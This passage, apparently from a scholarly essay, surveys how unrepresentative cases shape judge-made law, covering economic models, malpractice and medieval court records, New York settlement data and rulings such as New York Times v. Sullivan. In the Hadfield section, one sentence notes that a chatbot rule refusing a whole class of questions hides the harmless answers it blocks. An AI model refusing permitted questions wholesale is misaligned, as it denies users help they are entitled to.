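| 0.6 | 0.9 | Claimant | Claimant loses | 0.1 | Moves the cutoff to 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | Claimant | Claimant loses | 0.3 | Keeps 0.5, and the claimant loses |

The second claimant rightly wins, but every later claimant whose x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.6 also wins, including those who barely suffered and should lose.

In this model, no case bends a rule that can take in every relevant fact, because the best rule already gives the right answer. Where a special hardship is present, more important cases are more likely to bend the rule, since a larger e justifies a larger move in the cutoff. Closer cases are also more likely to bend it, because they need a smaller move and conflict with the rule more often. At x₁ = 0.6, 40 percent of claimants deserve to win despite the cutoff, compared with 20 percent at 0.8. But when a close case bends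 the rule, it does less damage, because the cutoff moves only a short distance.

Garcia's claim fell far short of the cutoff. In the model, a case like hers rarely bends a rule, but the distortion is severe when it does. A cutoff low enough to cover someone with a few dubbed lines would cover most people on a film set.

To calculate the expected distortion, Shahshahani assumes that e is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1/2. The cutoff then stays the same in five-sixths of cases and moves by an average of 1/8 in the rest, so the expected distortion is 1/6 × 1/8, or 1/48.

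That is about 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the harm looks even smaller when measured by wrong decisions. Under the same assumptions, a cutoff at r gets 1/4 + (r − 1/2)² of future cases wrong, so moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the error rate from 25 to 26 percent. Averaged over all cases, bending adds about 0.4 of a percentage point. The rule's inability to take account of x₂ adds 25 points, about sixty times as much. If the model is even roughly right, a rule like the one in Winterbottom causes more errors by leaving out relevant facts than by being bent in hard cases.

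The judge in the model knows the best rule exactly, so she never misreads a case, but she gives the present case far more weight than a single case deserves. A judge who properly counted every future case would set e close to zero and never bend the rule. Later judges in the model cannot undo what she does. Schauer would object to the first of the four results because he suspects that ordinary cases also distort rules, simply by being the ones in front of the judge.

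Shahshahani also assumes that the case is drawn at random, which the previous section gave reasons to doubt. Without that assumption, the expected distortion could be smaller or larger, depending on which cases reach court. If Priest and Klein are right and trials come from near the line, say within 0.05 of it, the expected distortion falls by about half, to 0.011, because close cases bend the rule often but only slightly. If severe hardship brings people to court, as the national survey of injuries suggested, the distortion rises. If every claimant had x₂ = 1, the expected distortion would double to 1/24, and every bend would favor claimants.

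Another version of the model adds a trial court, which finds the facts and can shade them to get the result it wants. An appeals court may then distort its rule to discourage the shading, so even a case without special hardship can make bad law. The cases most likely to make bad law are a moderate distance from the line. When a case is very close to the line or very far from it, the appeals court either accepts the trial court's facts or is so clearly opposed to them that the trial court doesn't try to shade them.

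### Litigators who choose their cases

Impact litigators are lawyers who care less about a client than about the rule the client's case might produce. The lawyers who fought school segregation for the NAACP, the American civil rights organization, are the famous example. Shahshahani finds that an impact litigator with a little power over which case is heard reduces the distortion, even if she wants a terrible rule. This is surprising because impact litigators look for a plaintiff whose story will move a judge, which one would expect to make the distortion worse.

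In the model, the litigator looks at one randomly drawn case and either brings it or passes. If she passes, another random case makes the law. A litigator who wants the cutoff at 1/2, as the court does, passes only if the case would move the cutoff by more than 1/48, the distortion she expects from the next draw. Her choice reduces expected distortion from 1/48 (about 0.021) to 0.003.

An extremist who wants the cutoff at 1, so that every claimant wins, accepts any case that would push the cutoff up. She rejects only the one case in twelve that would pull it below 1/2. Those cases account for half of the expected distortion, and a new random draw replaces each one she rejects. The expected distortion is then 7/576, or about 0.012, which is still some 40 percent lower than without her veto.

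The model's welfare measure counts the distance from 1/2 but ignores the direction. Random cases produce rules that are too generous and rules that are too strict equally often, but when the extremist chooses the cases, nearly all the remaining errors favor claimants. A defendant might reasonably prefer the larger but more balanced errors that come from random cases.

Giving the litigator more power to reject cases can eventually do harm. In a simpler version of the model, every case moves the cutoff to its own location, and the litigator can reject several cases in a row. Without her, the cutoff lands an average of 0.25 away from the best one, which is 0.5. With unlimited rejections, she gets exactly the cutoff she wants, so society is better off with her only if that cutoff is within 0.25 of the best one. A litigator who wants 0.8 reduces the average distance slightly, to 0.241, when she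 can reject one case. If she can reject enough cases, she fixes the cutoff near 0.8, which is about 0.3 away from the best one and worse than leaving the cases to chance.

Shahshahani's real-world example is Javins v. First National Realty Corp. (1970), in which a federal appeals court in Washington held that tenants' duty to pay rent depends on the landlord's keeping the home habitable. A legal services office picked a sympathetic tenant and brought bags of dead mice and roaches to the courtroom. Private landlord-tenant suits also continued to shape the law, so the office's influence stayed modest. The example is weak evidence, as Shahshahani more or less admits, because nobody can observe the rule that other cases would have produced.

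A litigator can also mislead lower courts even when the high court never bends its rule. Dutz, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation*, model lower courts that decide each new case like the nearest case a high court has already decided. Suppose cases lie on a line from 0 to 1, the high court would rule for plaintiffs only below 0.2, and a litigator wants them to win up to 0.4. She brings a case at 0.15, which the plaintiff wins, and another at 0.65, which the plaintiff loses. The high court has decided both as it thinks right, but the lower courts follow the nearer precedent and so now rule for plaintiffs up to the midpoint, 0.4.

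The litigator has to plan ahead. If she starts with a losing case at 0.45, the best boundary she can ever reach is 0.325, because the high court will not give her a win above 0.2 to pair with it. Dutz and colleagues show that a litigator who picks the most useful case at each step can permanently damage her own cause, and that she may sometimes have to make the law worse for herself before it gets better. Their model is deliberately crude, and the result depends on the assumptions that the lower courts extrapolate mechanically and that no opponent brings a case at 0.3, which would show those courts what the high court really thinks.

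### Why bad rules might attract lawsuits

In Shahshahani's model the first ruling is final. Real precedents face new challenges, and in the 1970s several economists argued that bad precedents are challenged more often. If so, the skew in which cases reach court would be useful, because courts would spend their time on the rules that most need changing.

Paul Rubin made the argument in 1977 and looked back on it with some disappointment in a survey, *Judge Made Law* (Rubin, 1998). A rule is efficient here if it minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions. Suppose a rule makes a railroad pay for crop fires that the neighboring landowner could prevent more cheaply. Over the coming years, the rule will cost the railroad $100,000 and bring the landowner $40,000, and the other $60,000 is waste. A fire breaks out, and both sides think there is a 50% chance that a court would overturn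 the rule.

A trial is then worth $50,000 to the railroad in future savings, while the landowner expects to lose only $20,000 from it. The landowner won't pay enough to buy the railroad off, so they go to court unless a trial would cost them more than $30,000 combined. If the figures are reversed, so that the rule costs the railroad $40,000 and brings the landowner $100,000, the rule is worth keeping and the landowner will pay the railroad to drop its challenge.

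Efficient rules can prevail most of the time even if judges decide cases at random, as long as litigants challenge inefficient rules more often. Suppose litigants challenge an inefficient rule in 40 percent of years and an efficient one in 10 percent, and judges decide every challenge by tossing a coin. Judges then overturn an inefficient rule in 20 percent of the years it is in force and an efficient one in 5 percent, so in the long run the efficient rule is in force four-fifths of the time. It never becomes permanent, because any challenge can overturn it.

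George Priest, who later built the settlement model with Klein, reached a similar conclusion in the same year. He argued that inefficient rules lead to costlier disputes, and that people litigate more when more is at stake. Under the condition for a trial in the previous section, for example, doubling the damages from $90,000 to $180,000 cuts the disagreement needed for a trial from one third to one sixth. Priest's argument applies even to parties who will never be affected by the rule again, whereas Rubin's requires both sides to have a continuing interest in it.

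William Landes and Richard Posner objected that a lawsuit can also strengthen a precedent. A railroad that challenges the rule and loses may be worse off than if it had not sued, so it has less reason to try. Jack Hirshleifer raised a more serious objection, that when one side is better organized, litigation selects for the rule that side prefers, whether or not it is efficient. If the railroad faces a hundred landowners with $400 each at stake, instead of a single landowner, none of them will pay for a trial over the rule, and the railroad can keep suing until it gets the law it wants.

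In *Common Law and Statute Law*, Rubin (1982) argued that interest groups can use judge-made law much as they use legislation. By 1998 he had concluded that the models had failed to explain why the common law should be efficient, perhaps because it is less efficient than its admirers thought.

The one direct test of convergence here is also discouraging. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, followed 461 state appeals decisions from 1970 to 2005 on when people in construction disputes can sue outside their contracts for purely financial losses. The law never settled, and it developed differently in different states. They found that the parties' relative economic power was one influence, roughly as Hirshleifer would have predicted. A single rule in a single industry can't refute a general theory, but the theory should work best for commercial rules like this one.

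### Judges who add a fact

Judges themselves may also correct a rule. Later judges often "distinguish" a precedent, meaning that they accept it but hold that a further fact makes the new case different. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) models this with the case of a dog that bites a man. Two facts matter, the dog's aggressiveness and how crowded the place was, each measured from 0 to 1. If they add up to at least 1, the owner should have used a leash and so should be liable. By this rule, even a golden retriever needs a leash on a playground, while a pit bull can run free in an empty forest.

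In the first case to reach an appeals court, only the dog's aggressiveness comes up. The judge sets a threshold for it, say 1/2, and the law now gives the wrong result in a quarter of cases. When crowding matters in a later case, the second judge must accept the old threshold but can add a crowding threshold for gentle dogs and another for fierce ones, and the result depends on which side she favors.

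| Second judge | Gentle dog's owner liable if crowding exceeds | Fierce dog's owner liable if crowding exceeds | Wrong outcomes | Share of errors favoring owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Never liable | Always liable | 25% | Half |
| Even-handed | 0.75 | 0.25 | 12.5% | Half |
| Leans toward owners | 0.875 | 0.375 | 15.6% | Nine tenths |
| Cares only about owners | Never liable | 0.5 | 25% | All |

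An unbiased judge halves the errors in the law. A moderately biased judge also makes the law more accurate, but the remaining errors tend to favor the parties she prefers. The most biased judge does not improve the law's accuracy.

Gennaioli and Shleifer call their main result the Cardozo Theorem, after Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote the MacPherson opinion and believed that "the eccentricities of judges balance one another". Adding the second fact improves the law on average over all the orders in which the judges might sit. This holds however polarized the judges are, as long as changing a precedent takes them little effort. Some polarization even helps, because judges who mostly agree with a precedent won't make the effort to add the second fact to it.

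The balancing comes from assuming that judges who favor owners and judges who favor victims are equally common. The theorem also requires that biased judges still dislike making mistakes and can add only relevant facts. Even then, the law improves only on average. It reaches the best two-fact rule only if every judge is unbiased, changing the law takes little effort, and wrongly punishing an owner harms society exactly as much as wrongly excusing one.

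Gennaioli and Shleifer's model and Shahshahani's start from almost the same setup, with two relevant facts, a rule that uses one of them, and a quarter of cases decided wrongly. Shahshahani assumes the law can never take the second fact into account, so a judge who responds to it does harm. Gennaioli and Shleifer assume it can, so the same sympathy may be the start of a better rule. Garcia's case seems to fit Shahshahani's assumption, since it is hard to imagine a workable copyright law that depended on death threats. The coach driver's case fits Gennaioli and Shleifer's, but the judges in 1842 thought they were facing the kind of case Shahshahani describes, and they could not have used either model to discover their mistake.

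### When the informative cases stop coming

A judge can add crowding to the law of dog bites only if a case about crowding reaches her. Gillian Hadfield argued in 1992 that the law itself may prevent this. She restates the point in *The Quality of Law* (Hadfield, 2006), where she argues that litigation necessarily gives courts a biased sample because rules change what people do. If the law requires a leash for every dog that is at all aggressive, owners comply, and no court learns that unleashed pit bulls in forests bite nobody. Even judges who want the best rule then lack the evidence to find it. A rule that makes a chatbot refuse a whole class of questions would have the same effect, because nobody would see the harmless answers it prevented.

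Her objection depends on people mostly obeying the rules and on courts learning only from the disputes that reach them, whereas a legislature can send out investigators. Her 2006 model leaves out this bias, but courts in it can still fail to learn because litigants have to pay to educate them. The law adapts to new circumstances only if evidence costs less than the amount at stake, judges gain something by adapting a rule, and courts already know enough to keep their mistakes fairly rare.

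Baker and Mezzetti's *A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence* (2010) shows that limited time alone can leave a court with permanent errors, even when cases arrive at random and all the judges want the same efficient rule. The court in their model is trying to find an unknown point on a line, below which an activity does more good than harm. It can take the time to investigate each case or decide it quickly by its resemblance to earlier ones. If investigation takes little time relative to the harm of the errors it prevents, the court eventually finds the right point. Otherwise, it stops investigating while it is still unsure, and some mistakes become permanent.

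Parameswaran (2018), in *Endogenous cases and the evolution of the common law*, extends this model by letting people respond to the law, as Hadfield said they would. Firms choose in turn how much to produce, and production creates a nuisance for the neighbors, such as smoke. The court doesn't know how harmful the smoke is and learns from the cases it hears. It rules some levels of output reasonable and others unreasonable, leaving a gap between them where the law is unclear.

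Suppose courts have cleared factories that produce up to 40 units and condemned those that produce 70 or more. The true line is at 60, but everyone knows only that it lies between 40 and 70, with every point equally likely. Going from 40 units to 50 would earn a firm another $1 million, but with a one-in-three chance that the court finds 50 unreasonable and orders the firm to pay the neighbors $9 million. The expected cost is $3 million, so the firm stays at 40, and so does the next identical firm. No case arises between 40 and 70, the court learns nothing more, and society permanently goes without the worthwhile production between 40 and 60.

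Parameswaran's general result is that the law settles because nobody still has a reason to test it. The end of lawsuits therefore doesn't mean that the courts have found the right rule, though observers might conclude that it does. The result also complicates the usual advice that judges should rule narrowly and leave the rest to later cases, which may never come. It assumes, however, that firms consider only their immediate profit. A firm that expected to operate for decades might accept one risky lawsuit in exchange for years of extra production.

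*The Evolution of the Common Law with Strategic Litigants* (Parameswaran and Samuel, 2025) models litigants who do look ahead. In the model, clarifying the law usually helps defendants. The factory example suggests why. Uncertainty already limits firms to 40 units, so a ruling on the gap could let them produce more but could hardly make them produce less. Plaintiffs therefore prefer to settle or drop their claims, even if going to court would cost them nothing. When the plaintiff is a regulator, this reluctance to litigate may look like a cozy relationship with the industry, but the model predicts it most strongly for regulators who care about the long run.

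In the previous section, a company facing many similar suits had reason to settle because it feared an unfavorable rule. Here the lack of a rule holds a company back, so one with a long horizon will deliberately create a test case by doing something just legally doubtful enough that the regulator has to sue.

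## What court records and doctrinal histories show

Parties usually keep settlements secret, so researchers can seldom compare disputes that went to trial with those that didn't. There have been at least three exceptions. Doctors have reread insurers' files, a historian has used the verdicts that medieval juries gave even in settled cases, and a court has opened confidential reports of what New York plaintiffs received. The medical and medieval records show large differences between settled and tried cases, but the New York records show almost none.

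### Malpractice claims that doctors reread

*Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) examined a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. Surgeons, obstetricians and internists, some still finishing their training, spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file. They decided whether the patient had been injured and then rated, from 1 to 6, the strength of the evidence that a medical error had caused the injury. A rating of 4 or more counted as an error. By this test, 889 claims involved an error and 515 involved an injury without one.

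Of the malpractice claims that involved no error, 23 percent went to trial, compared with 10 percent of those that did involve one. About 57 percent of the tried claims therefore involved no error, compared with 37 percent of all the claims. Plaintiffs won 21 percent of the verdicts, while 61 percent of the claims resolved out of court brought some payment. Someone who saw only the trials would wrongly conclude that most of the claims involved no error.

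Screening models predict this pattern when the doctor knows more than the patient, but it would also appear if doctors had more to lose. Klerman and Lee point out that the files can't separate the two explanations. The files do give some support to Priest and Klein's idea that close cases are hard to predict. *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"* (Studdert and Mello, 2007) re-examined the same claims and found that payment failed to match merit more often where the reviewers had thought the question of error a close call.

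The reviewers knew how each claim had ended because removing that information from the files was impractical. The researchers told them to ignore it, but a doctor who knows that a jury cleared a colleague may be more likely to find no error. That would exaggerate the difference between tried and settled claims. Second reviewers reread a tenth of the files and agreed fairly well with the first reviewers about error (a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but less well in cases of missed diagnosis.

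The files also begin with a written demand for compensation. Studdert and colleagues note that earlier research found most patients injured by negligence never sue. The study therefore measures how settlement changes a mix of claims that already excludes most of the possible ones.

### Verdicts in cases that had already settled

In the 1240s an Englishman named John, son of Benedict, caught Ivo Quarel and some companions fishing without permission. Ivo hit him on the head with a hatchet, carried him off by boat to the next county, and planted linen on him to make him look like a burglar. John prosecuted them himself, as crime victims commonly did. The two sides settled before the king's judges arrived, but the judges asked the jury about the case anyway. The jurors said Ivo was guilty, and he had to promise the king forty marks, or about $40,000.

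Klerman's *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation* uses cases like this one to see what juries thought of disputes that had settled. Jurors at the time came from the neighborhood and reported what they already knew, so they could reach a verdict without the prosecutor's help. After 1239, judges usually sent defendants to a jury whether or not they had settled. People across the country took years to learn this, and some defendants settled because they believed it would protect them.

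These are the verdicts from 1239 to 1263 in cases where the records are complete:

| How the case ended | Cases | Innocent | Partly guilty | Guilty as charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor dropped it | 57 | 74% | 5% | 21% |
| Parties settled | 60 | 10% | 8% | 82% |
| Parties went to trial | 123 | 33% | 30% | 37% |

A partly guilty defendant might have beaten the prosecutor, say, but not robbed him. (Klerman and Lee's later review gives the 82 and 37 percent figures the wrong way round.)

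Most guilty defendants settled, as doctors who had made errors did nearly eight centuries later. Klerman thinks these defendants had more at stake than their accusers, because the fines went to the king and the victim got nothing from a conviction. They may also have known more about what had happened. Either difference would explain the results in the table, so the medieval records, like the malpractice files, can't be used to choose between the models.

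Selection helped defendants in the theft cases that went to trial, but a researcher with only trial results could easily miss this. Juries convicted in 56 percent of the theft cases that went to trial and found guilt in 75 percent of those that had settled. The conviction rate at trial was still above 50 percent because most defendants in the original pool were guilty. If defendants had more at stake, Priest and Klein's theory would usually predict a rate below 50 percent, so the trial results alone would seem to contradict it.

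Missing verdicts are the main weakness. Of the 128 cases known to have settled, 68 have no recorded verdict. If all those defendants were innocent, the share guilty as charged would fall from 82 to 38 percent, and settled cases would no longer differ from tried ones. Klerman thinks this implausible because clerks carefully recorded innocent verdicts in cases that prosecutors dropped. He also considers whether juries treated settlement as a sign of guilt. They may have, but that inference would have made sense only if guilty people did settle more often.

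### The New York settlements

Since 1957, most New York City lawyers who work for a share of the winnings have had to file a statement when a case closes, even if the client got nothing. For *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (2017), Helland, Klerman and colleagues obtained a court order to study the confidential statements filed in Manhattan and the Bronx from 2004 to 2013. The statements cover 292,689 cases, mostly personal-injury claims.

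The average settlement was $89,168 and the average judgment was $92,534, counting the 71 percent of judgments in which the plaintiff received nothing. The medians were further apart, at $12,000 for settlements and zero for judgments. To compare the whole range of outcomes, the researchers counted each award at 29 percent of its value, assuming that plaintiffs were equally likely to win whatever the size of their claims. The two distributions then look very similar on a graph. They still differ in formal statistical tests, largely because settlements cluster at round numbers such as $25,000.

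*Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* uses these records to suggest that selection effects could be tiny. The match between the averages is weaker evidence than it looks. There were only 3,849 judgments, and a few enormous awards dominate their average, which could easily have been $20,000 higher or lower by chance. Settlements may also differ from what a court would have awarded. Helland and colleagues acknowledge that high-damages cases could have settled more often while defendants drove harder bargains, leaving the averages the same.

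The New York study compares cases by how much money was at issue, whereas the malpractice and medieval studies compare them by who was in the right. Fault could strongly affect which cases settle even if value does not. The evidence on value is also mixed. Leandra Lederman compared settled and tried cases in the US Tax Court and, according to Klerman and Lee, found that those with more money at stake were more likely to go to trial. In the two studies with an independent measure of fault, defendants in the wrong tended to settle, and the New York records cannot contradict this because they have no such measure.

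### How many cases really settle

Lawyers often say that 95 percent of cases settle. Helland and colleagues say the figure may come from a misreading of H. Laurence Ross's classic study of car-insurance claims from 1962. Only 4 percent of those claims went to trial, but another 32 percent ended without a trial or payment, so 64 percent settled.

In the most careful modern count, Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers found settlement rates of 57.7 and 71.6 percent in two federal trial courts. Klerman and Lee's estimate of about two thirds is based on figures like these. The true rates may be lower, because court dockets often don't show whether a plaintiff settled or gave up. Eisenberg and Lanvers classed fewer than 1 percent of their cases as abandoned, but New York lawyers reported that their clients had abandoned 13 percent of cases.

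The New York rate is much higher, and it depends heavily on which cases go into the denominator:

| New York cases counted | Share that settled |
|---|---|
| All cases with a closing statement | 84.2% |
| Cases in which the plaintiff filed a lawsuit | 91.0% |
| Cases the plaintiff did not abandon | 98.5% |

Injury claims handled by experienced lawyers on both sides in one city may in fact settle more often than federal cases. Federal judges ended about 13 percent of the cases in Eisenberg and Lanvers's study by ruling on motions, while New York judges and juries together decided less than 2 percent.

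### Win rates and trial rates

Researchers can check whether win rates vary with trial rates as a model predicts, even without data on settled cases. Waldfogel (1993) did this in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, using American federal records to compare types of case and judges. Plaintiffs won close to half of trials where parties took only about a tenth of cases to trial, but win rates ranged widely where trials were common. He inferred that tried cases were unrepresentative of filed ones, and that plaintiffs had more at stake in contract and property-rights cases while defendants had more at stake in tort cases, which include most injury claims.

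Waldfogel later compared cases that ended early with cases that ended late and found that win rates moved toward 50 percent as litigation went on. That favors Priest and Klein over the simplest models in which one side knows more, since those predict that win rates will shift in favor of the better-informed side. But in American courts each side can usually demand the other's documents before trial, so the better-informed side may have lost most of its advantage by then.

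Taiwan offers a harder test of the Priest and Klein model because parties there have no broad right to each other's evidence. *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?* (Chang and Hubbard, 2018) analyzed 476,709 civil cases from Taiwan. Only 24 percent settled, and plaintiffs won at least part of what they asked for in about 85 percent of the rest. Courts like these are far from the limit in which the model predicts that plaintiffs win half of all trials.

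Chang and Hubbard grouped the cases by court, procedure, subject and year, and found that groups with higher settlement rates had win rates only slightly closer to 50 percent. When they left out debt collection cases, a settlement rate 10 percentage points higher went with a win rate about 1.2 points closer to 50 percent. They found no clear relationship among cases worth more than $75,000.

Part of this small effect may have nothing to do with close cases. In about 17 percent of the cases other than debt collection, the plaintiff won by default, often because the defendant never responded. A type of case with many such defendants would have few settlements and many wins for plaintiffs, even if nobody disagreed about the merits. Chang and Hubbard also count every withdrawn case as settled, although some of those plaintiffs may have given up.

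Peter Siegelman and John Donohue asked whether selection is so strong that win rates provide no information about the cases people bring. They studied job-discrimination suits, reasoning that people who lose their jobs in a recession struggle to find new ones and so are more willing to sue over weak claims. If settlement removed all effect of these claims on trial outcomes, plaintiffs would win trials at the same rate in recessions as in good years, but they won less often. Klerman and Lee, who know of no other direct test, conclude that selection is only partial. That conclusion depends on recession suits being weaker, and recessions might also change how juries see employers or how hard employers fight.

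Gelbach's objection that almost any model can fit almost any result applies to all of this work. Chang and Hubbard accept this, so they don't assume unequal stakes or information without a prior reason. That makes their test meaningful, but different assumptions can still explain their results another way. The malpractice files and medieval verdicts are better evidence that selection exists, because they include an outside judgment of the settled cases.

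### Three rulings with unusual facts

These studies examine which disputes reach a verdict, not the law that judges went on to make. To study that law, legal scholars have relied mostly on the histories of particular rulings. Schauer presents three rulings that the facts of their cases may have distorted, and he claims only that they show such distortion is possible.

In March 1960 the *New York Times* printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. It got several details wrong about events in Montgomery, Alabama, saying for instance that the police had arrested King seven times when they had arrested him four. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police, sued for libel although the advertisement didn't name him, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 1964 in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, holding that a public official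 can't recover damages for a false statement about official conduct without proving that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

The facts were unusually favorable to the newspaper. The errors were trivial, the award was huge, and the official belonged to a segregationist government that was trying to silence its critics. But the rule also applies when a local paper carelessly accuses an honest mayor of taking bribes. In 1967 the Court extended it to public figures who hold no office.

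Sullivan's suit was typical of the libel suits then threatening national news coverage of the South, though not of published falsehoods about officials in general. Justice Hugo Black noted that Alabama officials had eleven libel suits pending against the *Times* and five against the broadcaster CBS. An ordinary libel suit might not have revealed the threat to news coverage at all. A court that understood all this could still have decided to protect some careless mistakes in order to stop ruinous lawsuits.

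Other countries provide a rough comparison. In the 1990s the highest courts of Canada, Australia and England each considered the American rule in disputes whose facts were very different from Alabama's, and declined to adopt it. One would expect this result if the Alabama facts had led the Supreme Court to go further than it otherwise would have. But American law gives free speech unusual weight, so the Supreme Court might have reached the same rule in a case with less striking facts.

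Schauer's second example is Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999). In 1993, a tire blew out on Patrick Carmichael's minivan, causing a crash that killed a passenger. The plaintiffs' expert looked at the tire, felt it, and concluded that it had been defective, although it had bald spots and two badly repaired punctures. The Supreme Court had recently told federal judges to check that scientific testimony was reliable before letting a jury hear it. In Kumho, the Court extended that duty to every kind of expert, including accountants, handwriting examiners and police officers who explain drug slang.

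An expert this easy to doubt may have made the broader duty look more attractive than a good accountant would have. But the justices also considered how a judge might assess other experts, such as a perfume tester. Their opinion lets trial judges choose which checks suit which expert, and this flexibility limits the damage that one unusual witness can do.

People v. Collins (1968) involved a robbery in Los Angeles. Witnesses saw a blonde woman with a ponytail run away and a Black man with a beard and mustache driving a yellow car. The prosecutor invited the jury to assign a probability to each feature, such as 1 in 10 for a partly yellow car and 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. He multiplied six of these figures and got 1 in 12 million.

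California's highest court reversed Malcolm Collins's conviction. Nobody had offered evidence for the individual probabilities, and multiplying them was invalid because the features overlap. Men with beards, for example, often have mustaches. Even if the figure of 1 in 12 million had been correct, it would not have been the chance that the couple was innocent. At that rate, if one couple among 12 million fits the description, there is about a 42 percent chance that at least one other does too.

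Lawyers came to cite Collins as a warning about statistics in court, but the case involved an exceptionally bad use of them. If it also made judges suspicious of sound calculations, one prosecutor's mistakes distorted the law. The court said it did not disapprove of mathematics in general, and by 1999 it was accepting multiplied probabilities for DNA matches, where laboratories had data on how common each genetic marker was. Any distortion was therefore at least partly reversible once judges had better statistical evidence.

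None of the three histories can show what libel law would look like if the Supreme Court had started from a representative set of libel disputes. Schauer notes that the US Constitution lets federal courts decide only live disputes, so they can't provide that comparison by assembling a balanced set of cases first. His examples are also a selected sample. A scholar looking for distortion will remember rulings with strange facts and sweeping rules, and is less likely to think of a strange case that produced a good rule or an ordinary case that produced a bad one.

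### Judging only the searches that found something

In American search-and-seizure law, the skew comes from how courts enforce the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Since Mapp v. Ohio in 1961, courts across the country have enforced it largely by excluding evidence that the police obtained illegally. This gives a driver with cocaine in his trunk a strong reason to challenge the search, but it doesn't help a driver whose trunk was empty, because there is no evidence to exclude. She can sue for damages, but she will often recover little, and officers are generally immune unless they broke clearly established law.

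Judges therefore decide what counts as a reasonable search mostly by looking at searches that found evidence. Justice Robert Jackson complained of this in his 1949 dissent in Brinegar v. United States. He was convinced that the police carried out many unlawful searches of innocent people, "about which courts do nothing, and about which we never hear".

Police records suggest how many searches court cases can leave out. In Floyd v. City of New York (2013), a federal judge reviewed the city's practice of stopping and frisking people on the street. Between January 2004 and June 2012, officers carried out about 2.3 million frisks and found a weapon in 1.5 percent of them, or roughly 35,000. Only those frisks could have led to a courtroom argument about a weapon, which leaves out more than 2.2 million others.

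In *Warrants and Fourth Amendment Remedies* (1991), William Stuntz worried that hindsight would bias judges. A judge who knows that a car's trunk held cocaine will find it hard to believe that the officer had no good reason to open it. Stuntz saw this as an argument for warrants, because a judge who rules before a search doesn't yet know what the police will find. An AI developer would face the same problem if it reviewed only conversations that had ended in harm, since warning signs look clearer to someone who knows the ending.

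Akhil Amar, in *Fourth Amendment First Principles* (1994), instead attributed the problem to judges' reluctance to throw out proof of a serious crime. He argued that they stretch the law until the search looks legal. Guido Calabresi, a federal appeals judge, made a similar complaint in *The Exclusionary Rule* (2003). A ruling that preserves the case against one guilty defendant also lets the police search innocent people in the same way.

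Hindsight would make a judge misread the case, and reluctance would make her knowingly bend the rule. Both are plausible, but the way the law has developed doesn't clearly confirm either. In Kyllo v. United States (2001), federal agents had used a heat sensor to detect lamps in a home where a man was growing marijuana. In Riley v. California (2014), the police had found evidence of gang activity on a suspect's phone. The Supreme Court ruled for the defendant both times, and in both opinions it considered the privacy of everyone with a home or a phone. But the justices choose such cases to settle general questions. A trial judge ruling on the search of one car trunk has less reason to think about searches that find nothing.

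One could compare how judges treat the same kind of search in criminal trials and in damages suits. The suits would include some innocent people, but they would also be a skewed sample, because few people sue over a search unless it was outrageous. A judge who saw only such suits might make the rules too strict.

### A rule that never settled down

In the construction cases that Niblett, Posner and Shleifer followed, the economic loss rule did not become more stable as decisions accumulated, and the states' laws diverged. If later cases corrected the effects of earlier odd ones, the rule should have stabilized. The rule limits suits outside a contract for purely financial losses. For example, if a badly laid foundation cracks but injures nobody, the building's owner may have no claim against a careless subcontractor with whom she had no contract.

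Besides the parties' relative economic power, the researchers found two other influences on the law's path. State judges were swayed by federal rulings they had no duty to follow and by which legal claims the plaintiffs chose to bring.

Selection continues after a case reaches court, because plaintiffs choose which claims to make and judges mostly rule on the arguments that the parties present. If homeowners in one state claim that a builder was careless, while homeowners in another claim that a builder misled them, the two states' courts will face different questions about the same kind of cracked foundation and may create different exceptions to the rule.

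Even so, the study is weak evidence that unrepresentative cases caused the lack of agreement. State judges may have disagreed about how much to leave to contracts, whatever cases they saw. The decisions also come only from disputes that reached an appeal. To show that selection caused the differences, a researcher would have to compare those disputes, state by state, with construction disputes that ended earlier.

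## Experiments on judgment from a single vivid case

Researchers have run experiments with hundreds of judges in which they changed the litigant but kept the law the same. Court records don't allow this comparison, because each case happens only once. The experiments partly test Schauer's claim that a rule-maker who works from a single case tends to write a worse rule.

### How one case could stand in for thousands

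Schauer argues that a judge who writes a rule is likely to take the case in front of her as typical. The rule will cover many future cases, so she must estimate what they will look like and how they should be decided. She knows one case in great detail and has to imagine the rest, and people tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example.

A judge also has to decide the case in front of her, which adds two kinds of pressure. First, concentrating on a task makes people miss things they would otherwise see, as when pilots busy with the controls overlook another airplane, and this narrowed attention would make her misread the case. Second, she wants the right outcome for the people in her courtroom, which could make her knowingly bend the rule. She could rule against the deserving party and announce the rule that would be best for everyone else, but Schauer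 expects her to choose the rule that most directly gives the right result in this case.

Schauer accepts that a real case also teaches the judge something. He replies that the vivid examples in psychologists' experiments were informative too, yet people still made errors, so the measured distortion already accounts for the benefit. This is the weakest step in his argument. Such experiments usually compare people's estimates with the truth, or with the estimates of people who saw a different example. Someone who buys too much insurance because of a hurricane last week has overreacted, but someone who has never heard of hurricanes might buy none. Showing that cases make rules worse on balance would require comparing rules written with a case in view with rules written without one.

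### Availability, anchoring and framing

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily it comes to mind. Sherwin's *Judges as Rulemakers* cites an experiment in which husbands and wives overestimated their own contributions to the household chores, at least partly because each was more familiar with their own work. A judge who has studied one case for weeks is likewise far more familiar with it than with the thousands she will never see.

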